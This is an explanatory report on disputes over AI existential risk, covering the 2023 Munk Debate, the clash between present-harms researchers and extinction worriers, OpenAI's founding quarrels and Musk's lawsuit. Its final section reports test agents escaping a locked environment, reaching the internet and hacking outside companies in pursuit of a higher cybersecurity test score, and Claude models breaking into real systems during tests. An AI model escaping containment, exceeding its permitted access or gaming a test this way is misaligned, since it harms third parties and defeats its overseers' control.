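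Byrnes also thought Mitchell was asking for proof that nobody could supply. If astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships approaching, he wrote, no tested mathematical model would give the odds that the aliens would wipe us out, yet it would be absurd to call the odds negligible. But the astronomers in this comparison can see the fleet, and Mitchell thought there was no similar evidence of a threat from AI. She also noted that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had wrongly predicted superintelligent machines. Byrnes's better reply was that nobody should be 99% certain that an ability is more than 30 years away, since deep learning was an obscure corner of AI 30 years before the debate.

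Other listeners thought Mitchell had won the argument. According to Chartable's *Munk Debate on AI commentary*, Tim Scarfe and David Foster strongly agreed with her in a podcast about the debate and thought Bengio had relied more on speculation about future technology than on evidence from current systems.

Melanie Mitchell's emphasis has since shifted. Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* reports that she now describes AI as a form of "alien intelligence" and argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure what it can do. The Yale Review's *Melanie Mitchell* page lists her June 2026 essay on the "dangerous unknowns" in language models. If researchers can't measure AI's abilities well, they have reason to distrust alarming stories about it, but also to be less sure than Mitchell was in 2023 that the danger is remote.

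LeCun and Mitchell could each be right despite the conflict between them, and a listener could be partly persuaded by both. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that Mitchell is right that such AI is remote, and an 80% chance that LeCun is right that engineers will make it safe when it comes. That still leaves a 10% chance (0.5 × 0.2) that unsafe AI arrives fairly soon.

### The vote

Before the speeches, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. 92% said they might change their minds, which Griffiths thought could be a record for the series. In the final vote, 64% supported the motion and 36% opposed it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

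The swing is very weak evidence that the debate changed people's minds. The voting application failed at the end of the evening, so Griffiths asked for a show of hands, provisionally called the result a draw and promised to email a ballot to every ticket buyer. Karl von Wendt (2023) notes in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that nobody outside the organisation knows how many people sent one back. The two votes therefore came from different groups of people. If 50% of the original opponents and 44% of the original supporters had answered the email, the count would have been 64% to 36% without anyone changing their mind.

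The Hub's *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but three percentage points was the net change. A quarter of the audience could have switched sides and produced the same figure, if nearly as many switched in one direction as in the other.

Von Wendt, who says he is "heavily biased" towards Bengio and Tegmark, had expected them to win easily. About two thirds of those who voted supported the motion both times, and there is no reliable evidence that opinion shifted. He suspects that Mitchell's flat dismissal made LeCun seem reasonable and moderate by comparison, but he calls this highly speculative, and there may be no shift to explain.

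### How the speakers talked past each other

Byrnes puts the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years above 10%, so he sided with Bengio and Tegmark. But he found five ways in which the speakers had failed to address each other's arguments, and most of his complaints apply to all four of them.

One source of confusion was whether to judge the threat before or after accounting for efforts to prevent it. LeCun said there was no existential threat because engineers would deal with it, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit the threat so that engineers would deal with it. Byrnes compared this to fires spreading through a city, which look like a minor problem to an outsider because the fire chief takes them seriously. On stage, Bengio made a similar point when he told LeCun that proposing solutions to the safety problem "means that there is a problem". Byrnes thought this caused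 only a little of the confusion, and it doesn't apply to Mitchell, who saw no problem to solve.

The speakers also drifted into arguing about dates and language models, neither of which was in the motion. Byrnes wrote that nobody would object to calling a giant meteor an existential threat if astronomers found it was due to hit the Earth in 2123. He was most critical of his own side on this point. He thought Bengio came close to conceding that AI would justify concern only if it was less than 20 years away, even though Bengio had told The Hub that work should start now whether the wait was three years or thirty.

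The debaters also digressed into policy. Tegmark wanted companies to prove that powerful AI is safe before they release it, as drug makers must, and LeCun argued for open-source development. Byrnes treats policy as a separate question from the size of the risk. He considers the risk very large but weakly opposed the ban on large training runs that others were proposing at the time.

Mitchell changed the subject to priorities in both her opening and closing statements, saying that talk of existential risk draws attention away from misinformation and bias. Byrnes replied that this assumes the motion is false. If the chance of extinction is above 10%, he argued, it deserves attention even if other problems get somewhat less.

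His remaining complaint was about "vibes", meaning that speakers on both sides chose arguments partly for the mood they created. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the recording, has an example from each side. Bengio brought up fossil fuel companies that had hidden the damage they did. Mitchell compared limits on AI to halting vaccines because of unfounded speculation. Each comparison contains a real argument, but it also associates the other side with people most of the audience would have disliked.

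The motion made some of this likely. Tegmark said, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", while LeCun called the risk "negligible". Both statements would be true if the chance were one in a billion. The disagreement that mattered was over the size of the risk. Von Wendt understood Tegmark to put it above 10%, and LeCun to put it about as low as the risk of an asteroid wiping us out.

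### Bengio's correction

Von Wendt's account included a table of the four speakers' views, which at first gave Bengio's probability of an existential risk from AI as 10% to 50%. Bengio commented that the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and wasn't exactly his own estimate. It came from a show of hands he had requested from researchers at a workshop on reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error. Most of them knew little or nothing about AI safety. Von Wendt corrected the table.

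The mistake was to treat a forecast about technology as a forecast of disaster. For example, if superhuman AI has a 50% chance of arriving and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe once it does, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Bengio calculates catastrophic risk by multiplying several separate probabilities. He suggests polling experts for them, and says the poll needs people from several fields besides AI, which a show of hands at a reinforcement learning workshop could not provide.

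## The dispute over present harms and future extinction

Researchers who study AI's present harms often share Melanie Mitchell's complaint that talk of extinction is a distraction, and many make it more angrily than she did in Toronto. Some of the anger goes back to a dispute at Google in late 2020.

### Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Hinton

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. She and Joy Buolamwini had already shown that facial analysis software misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, compared with 0.8% for white men. In 2020 she and six colleagues wrote a paper warning that large language models trained on text from the web pick up its prejudices.

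That November a Google executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove her name and those of several team members. According to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), Gebru offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and made future reviews more transparent. If it refused, she would leave after making sure her team could cope. She also emailed a list of women at Google's main AI lab, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia rejected the conditions and ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing the email to the list.

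Google says Gebru resigned, but Gebru says Google fired her. She had conditionally offered to resign at a later date, but Google ended her employment sooner, on a date it chose, so her description is closer to what happened. Google fired her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell), in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents out of the company. Simonite's sources said Mitchell had used a script to collect her own notes on alleged discrimination.

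When Hinton left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI, Margaret Mitchell said she was upset that he had not spoken out during his decade there, especially after Gebru's removal. She called it a privilege to jump past discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography. "He's skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off," she said in an Associated Press report.

Hinton responded in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). He said he had had no dealings with Gebru at Google and had decided not to comment on her firing because colleagues he knew and trusted disagreed about it. He had told CNN that her concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as AI taking over. Asked whether he stood by that, he said being replaced by something smarter was the more serious threat, but that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently".

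That is a reasonable excuse for staying out of a personnel dispute, but a weaker one for saying little about the paper's subject, since he could have discussed biased language models without judging who was at fault. He did not usually protest in public, though. In 2018 he objected to Google's work with the US military but did not join the more than 4,000 colleagues who signed an open letter, according to The Irish Times' *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* (2023).

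Hinton had also not always ranked a takeover first among AI's dangers. In a 2021 speech he called autonomous weapons "much more immediate and much more terrifying" than robots taking over, which he then thought was a very long way off (WHDH's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology’s dangers*). Margaret Mitchell's complaint may well be fair to Hinton's record, but it has no bearing on whether AI could kill everyone, and she didn't claim it did.

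### The distraction argument

The more general argument has three premises:

1. Attention is limited, and so are money, research talent and lawmakers' time.
2. Talk of extinction takes some of these away from the harms AI already does.
3. People who suffer those harms lose protection they would otherwise have had.

It follows that talk of extinction hurts people now. To conclude that the warnings should stop, one must also believe that this harm outweighs whatever they do to prevent extinction. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% will find that hard to believe, while someone who puts it near zero will hardly notice that they are making an additional assumption.

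The third premise has the strongest support. In 2023 police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours because facial recognition software had wrongly matched her to a carjacker. Workers in Kenya, some paid as little as $1.32 an hour, watched videos of murder and child abuse to help train ChatGPT to filter out such material. The victims of these harms can be identified, and the remedies, such as forbidding arrests based on a face match alone, require no new science.

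The first premise is true of any single budget, but the two causes don't always compete for it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI already does could make other existential risks worse, in which case reducing that damage would serve both causes. But some choices involve a trade-off. A lab that spends a month removing racist text from its training data helps people who face discrimination, but may do nothing to keep a future system under control.

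### Testing whether extinction talk distracts people

The second premise is a causal claim, so researchers can test at least part of it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, and preregistered their hypotheses before collecting data. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

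Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, another's described its present harms, and the third's described its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

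The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives those ratings. The adjusted P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

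| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are upward, though only one is statistically significant after the correction. The only result that a defender of the distraction argument could cite is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. But the third study used the same question with a larger sample and found a slight rise. Given its results, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

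Hoes announced the result by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, objected to the phrase but pointed out that any bias she had would have worked against the finding.

Warnings of extinction may not draw much public attention away from present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that such warnings have failed to mobilise the public, while messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern. They work for advocacy and campaign organisations, so they have a professional interest in which messages work. If they are right, people who fear extinction might win more support by talking about present harms.

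### Money, talent and laws

The Zurich experiments measured opinions, but the distraction argument depends on competition for limited resources, such as funding. Participants could rate both dangers highly without having to choose between them, as a research council must when it divides a limited budget. The participants were also members of the public who had read five headlines, and they don't decide what to fund or regulate. A foundation could move its whole AI budget from discrimination to extinction risk without affecting the survey results.

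*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, similarly treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) looks at institutions, starting with the arguments of critics such as the editors of *Nature*, who wrote in 2023 that doomsday talk fuels a race between nations and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the debate. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so he has a stake in the paper's conclusions.

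They found little evidence for the charge. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT more simply explained both the funding and the fear. Tobacco and energy executives had dominated policy debates by playing down risks. California's governor had vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models but signed several on current problems such as deepfakes. President Biden's executive order on AI had also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

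This is good evidence that politicians can deal with present harms while people around them talk about extinction, but it can't show how much more they would have done without that talk. The hardest case for Swoboda and colleagues is the British summit of November 2023, which they agree emphasised existential risk. They reply that climate summits also put global warming ahead of habitat loss. But a summit has a fixed agenda, and time spent on one subject leaves less for others, so the distraction argument probably holds for that event.

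In one survey, few AI researchers named extinction as their main worry, so the subject is unlikely to have drawn away most of the field's talent. A better test would count grants, hires and hours of legislative hearings on present harms and on extinction, before and after May 2023. It would also have to separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, which made every kind of AI risk more prominent.

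### The TESCREAL charge

Gebru also has a theory about where the warnings come from. She and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings;
- extropianism and cosmism, which look forward to settling space and creating new kinds of minds;
- singularitarianism, the belief that superhuman AI will arrive fairly soon;
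- rationalism, here meaning a community devoted to better reasoning that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded;
- effective altruism (EA), which tries to do the most good by evidence and reasoning;
- longtermism, which holds that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Their 2024 paper argues that the drive to build AGI grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they think that racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They criticize both those who want to speed AI up and those who fear it. Torres also objects on moral grounds that if the worst thing about extinction is that trillions of future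 people would never be born, longtermists might accept almost any harm to people alive today.

*Against TESCREALISM* replies that this is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an idea by its origin. A person can have a eugenicist great-great-grandfather without being a eugenicist. The reply is correct about extinction, because whether a future AI system would resist being switched off depends on the system, not on who first worried about it. The theory is also a rather poor fit for some of the people who warn about extinction. Hinton, for example, said he became alarmed after changing his mind about how well language models reason.

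But origins matter for other questions. Gebru and Torres ask why AGI became a goal of the field, and history is the right kind of evidence for that. A person's background also matters when they give a p(doom) without reasons, because listeners then have only that person's judgement to go on.

*The TESCREAL Bungle* concedes more, accepting that the acronym helps outsiders notice assumptions shared by people who disagree about AI. Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely and Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, yet both assume that the future will soon become very strange and that AI will largely determine it. The essay objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, and argues that the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone within 30 years has enough reason to worry without considering people not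 yet born.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on AGI's intellectual ancestry. They say researchers should build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test, instead of AGI, which is too undefined for anyone to test properly. Many people who fear extinction would agree. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to Yudkowsky's position on policy.

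### How rarely the two communities write together

For their part, AI safety researchers complain that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far apart the two groups are. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. Based on their keywords, 44.6% of these were purely about safety, 45.9% purely about ethics and 9.5% mixed.

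They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. The two sides are similar in size, so the figure would have been closer to half if authors had chosen co-authors without regard to field.

The split is real, but the 83.1% figure overstates how sharp it is. By the study's count, 51% of these authors had a mixed record. The percentages for safety, ethics and the whole network are consistent only if the calculation excluded those authors or assigned each of them to a side.

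The evidence that a few people connect the safety and ethics communities is also weaker than it first appears. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between the two communities, but the figure is still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels are randomly shuffled. Chains of up to five steps connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% under random labels. But such chains connect only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so part of the distance between the communities reflects how scattered ethics research is.

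"Safety" in this study includes work on robustness, interpretability (finding out how a model reaches its outputs) and tricks that get chatbots to break their rules. Many people who do this work may never think about extinction. The study therefore measures a division between two research communities, which only roughly matches the division between Gebru and Hinton. It also counts co-authorship, so two groups that constantly read and cite each other would still look separate if they rarely wrote papers together.

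Roytburg and Miller propose shared benchmarks, such as a test that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to make it break its rules and treats different groups of people fairly. They also want joint conference tracks, with reviewers from both fields and papers co-written by technical and social scientists. Finally, they suggest that the fields share methods. Interpretability tools could help auditors find bias inside a model, and ethicists' experience of involving the public in design could help safety researchers decide whose values a system should follow.

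The benchmark is probably the easiest to start, because one team could build it alone. Joint venues may be slower, because someone would have to reorganise a conference. Roytburg and Miller wrote for a conference whose stated purpose is to bring safety and ethics together, but its call for papers still put the two subjects in separate tracks.

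## The founders' quarrels over OpenAI

OpenAI's founders agreed that advanced AI could be catastrophic but fell out over who should control it, whereas Gebru and Hinton disagreed about which dangers matter most.

### Musk and Page

Elon Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because of an insult from Google co-founder Larry Page, then a close friend. Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. In his account, quoted in Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Page said that would be fine as long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about humans.

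The story rests largely on Musk's word, and Page does not seem to have told his side in public. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts the quarrel at a birthday party in 2013, as Fortune (2023) noted, while a *New York Times* account retold by Business Insider puts it at Musk's birthday party in 2015, with several guests listening. If the later date is right, the insult probably came too late to be the reason for OpenAI, because Musk had agreed to Sam Altman's plan for a new AI lab by 24 June, four days before his birthday. But Musk has described many late-night talks with Page about AI safety, so his distrust may well be older than the insult.

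Max Tegmark also recalls Page arguing passionately that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, in a passage from his book *Life 3.0* that Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* relays. Tegmark isn't a neutral witness, since Musk had given his institute money, but the passage makes it more likely that Page held roughly the view Musk describes. Most people in the extinction dispute disagree about whether AI will replace humanity, but Page seems to have disputed that this would be bad, a question that no experiment on AI systems could settle.

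Musk and Page were rivals even while they were friends. According to Isaacson, Musk urged Demis Hassabis not to sell DeepMind to Google, arguing that Page should not control the future of AI. Google bought it anyway in 2014. Musk also testified that Page stopped speaking to him after Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's best AI researchers, for OpenAI. If so, their friendship had survived their argument about human extinction and ended over the hiring of Sutskever.

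### OpenAI's founding and Musk's departure

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of court exhibits and emails that OpenAI published. The record is incomplete because the two sides in a lawsuit chose most of the material and the founders settled a lot by phone, but the founders wrote these messages years before anyone sued.

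Altman proposed that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, decide how to use the technology when the right use wasn't obvious. He also planned bylaws requiring board approval to release anything that might endanger humanity. OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In the same email he told his colleagues to pay whatever it took to hire the best people.

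By 2017 the founders had concluded they would need billions of dollars for computing power, according to OpenAI, and they began to design a for-profit company. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, noted that September that Musk seemed fairly immovable about owning 50% to 60% of it.

Musk set out his plan for the board on 13 September. Investors in a round that he dominated would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but expected this to change quickly. If the board grew to 16, his four seats would carry 25% of the votes. But he also wanted all but one of the existing directors to approve each new one, so any two of his four appointees could have stopped the board from growing and kept him in charge.

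A week later Brockman and Sutskever objected. They wrote that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", so it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* points out that they also had doubts about Altman. They didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

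Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over. He would stop paying unless they committed to staying at OpenAI as a nonprofit.

Altman's testimony in 2026 made Musk's demands sound more extreme. He said Musk had first suggested taking 90% of the equity (DW) and had refused to sign a promise to give up control later (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026)). Asked what would happen to that control if he died, Musk supposedly said it might pass to his children. Altman was a defendant and had reason to describe Musk this way. The 90% figure depends on Altman's memory, but the 2017 emails confirm that Musk wanted a majority.

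Musk gave a safety reason in court for his side of the quarrel. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he said that the people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns". His 2017 demand that OpenAI remain a nonprofit is consistent with that reason, but his next proposal conflicts with it. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google", and the next day he endorsed a suggestion from Andrej Karpathy, who ran AI at Tesla, that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". Musk left the board that February, and OpenAI said his departure would avoid a conflict of interest with Tesla.

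The evidence of a struggle for control is strong, but it doesn't show that Musk's fear was fake. Someone who believes that the wrong owner of AGI could ruin the world has a reason to want to own it himself. Brockman and Sutskever believed much the same thing, and concluded that nobody should have that much power, including Musk.

### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several other colleagues. He has since said that the group believed models would keep improving as developers used more computing power, and that this made work on alignment necessary as well. He has denied that they left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. In a 2024 interview he said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to pursue your own with people you trust.

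That last explanation is about control as well as safety, since the founders of a new company get to make its decisions. The founders' published emails don't cover this split, so outsiders depend mostly on press reports and participants' recollections. This makes the split harder to judge than Musk's departure.

Anthropic's conduct in 2022 is some evidence that the founders meant what they said. The company had a working version of its chatbot Claude that summer, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. The delay probably lost it a large commercial lead. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after the race had started.

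### Altman's removal and return

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him, including Sutskever, left the board.

Many people assumed that the directors had acted out of fear for safety. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for part of those five days, denied that any specific disagreement about safety was the cause. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board blamed a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, gave a different emphasis in 2024, saying that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

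These accounts can be reconciled. A board responsible for keeping AGI safe can't do its job if it doesn't believe the chief executive, so a dispute about honesty can also be about safety, even if nobody thinks the current product is dangerous. Musk's lawyers later used testimony from Toner, Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Whether Altman was honest with them has little bearing on how dangerous AI is.

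### Musk's lawsuit

Musk founded a rival company, xAI, in 2023. The following year he sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit mission that he had supported with about $38 million. He wanted Altman removed from the board. He also wanted more than $150 billion in damages, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026.

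The founders gave similar testimony about the danger. Musk said that AI "could kill us all" and might be smarter than any human by the next year. Altman said that the founders started OpenAI partly because no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (Fortune (2026)). Brockman said his main goal had always been the mission. Each side then accused the other of having wanted control.

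The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, kept the dangers of AI out of the case as far as she could. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that "we all could die as a result of artificial intelligence", she told him to stick to the issue at trial, TechRadar reported. With the jury out of the room, she also remarked that despite these risks Musk was building a company "in the exact same space". *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) describes the testimony of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Musk's side paid $5,000 an hour. Russell said that the winner-take-all struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity, a criticism that applies to Musk's company as much as to OpenAI.

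OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk worried about safety mainly when someone else was in charge, but didn't dispute that AGI could be dangerous. Musk insisted that OpenAI couldn't be safe because it sought a profit, then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company too. He also seemed not to recognise the informal name for OpenAI's reports on its models' safety tests. This suggests that he hadn't looked closely at the safety work he was condemning, though it doesn't refute his fears about AI.

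On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The limit was three years, and Musk had known of the for-profit arm since at least March 2019, when he asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, as Fortune pointed out, so neither side can cite the verdict as proof of its version of history.

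Musk said he would take the case to the federal appeals court because the ruling set a precedent "to loot charities" (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). Gonzalez Rogers thought his appeal might be difficult because the date was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer, the Miami Herald reported. xAI accused OpenAI in a separate suit of inducing an engineer to steal trade secrets. That suit failed in June, and xAI has appealed (MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

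### Building what you warn about

Altman argued in his first email to Musk that if somebody will build AI anyway, it should be somebody careful. Founders still give this reason for building a technology they fear. Anthropic makes the same argument, saying that labs focused on safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to developers who care less about safety.

The argument holds only if others would build AGI anyway, the new lab really is more careful than they are, and its arrival doesn't make everyone hurry. The third condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a lab thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if it stays out but only 10% if it joins and wins, and that it has an even chance of winning. If the risk stays at 20% when a rival wins, joining cuts the overall risk to 15%. But if the extra competition makes every lab less careful, so that the risk is 18% when the careful lab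 wins and 28% when a rival does, joining raises the overall risk to 23%.

The usual objection is that every competitor can claim to be more careful than its rivals. Altman said it about Google, and Musk said it about Google and then about OpenAI. They can't all be the most careful, though several could be more careful than the rivals they displace. An outsider learns very little from the claim alone, because a reckless founder would make it too. OpenAI was meant to protect the world from Google's lead, and within eight years Anthropic's founders and Musk thought they could improve on OpenAI.

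The founders can fairly answer that staying out would have achieved little, since Google had the money, the chips and much of the talent. OpenAI also tried to limit the damage from a race by promising, in its 2018 charter, to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Keeping that promise would give outsiders much better evidence of its motives than any speech. But OpenAI decides which rivals qualify, and it is still competing with all of them.

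The warnings could still be true. A founder can consistently think that AI might kill everyone and that the risk is lower with him in the race. The private emails also make it hard to believe that the founders invented the fear to sell products, since they were worried before they had a product. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He also called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool", so he knew that caution was useful to the company.

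But the founders' sincerity doesn't mean they were right about the size of the risk. The emails contain many plans for beating Google and very little argument about how likely extinction is. Much of the founders' fear was that a rival would use AI to rule the world, which people could survive.

Their private forecasts were also poor. In July 2017 Sutskever expected OpenAI to solve adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool an AI system, by the end of August, and thought robotics should be "completely solved" within three years. In 2018 Brockman believed OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Sutskever was right that convincing chatbots were coming, but he expected them by 2020 and they arrived in 2022. Both men's errors mostly made AGI seem closer and safety easier than they turned out to be, which is a reason to doubt founders' deadlines and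 their assurances that they will have the problem under control in time.

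## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the warnings of September 2026

By the summer of 2026, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for a way to slow their industry down. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a locked environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said it was the first breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause training. Later that month Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests.

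### The July letter

On 28 July employees of the frontier labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development deliberately (quoted in Willison, 2026), but left open whether anyone should slow down yet. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that a company or country that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so a slowdown has to be collective, and each party needs some way to verify that the others are keeping to it.

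More than 1,200 people had signed by 29 July (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and about 1,400 had by September. They included Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, but Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing. A count reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the first evening's signatures at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and presumably include many people who don't work on models, so the low percentages are weak evidence of what the other researchers thought.

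### The week of 8 September

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Pacific time, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and that neither was acting responsibly. He said both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

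Coxon complained that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to race, that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not accuse either company of faking its safety work. Forlini (2026) objected in Fortune that Coxon never said what anyone should do about the problem. That is a little unfair, since Coxon's sixth post suggested that the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

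Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct, and put the risk at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought the company was doing what it could, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on finding ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors (scalable oversight), added that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

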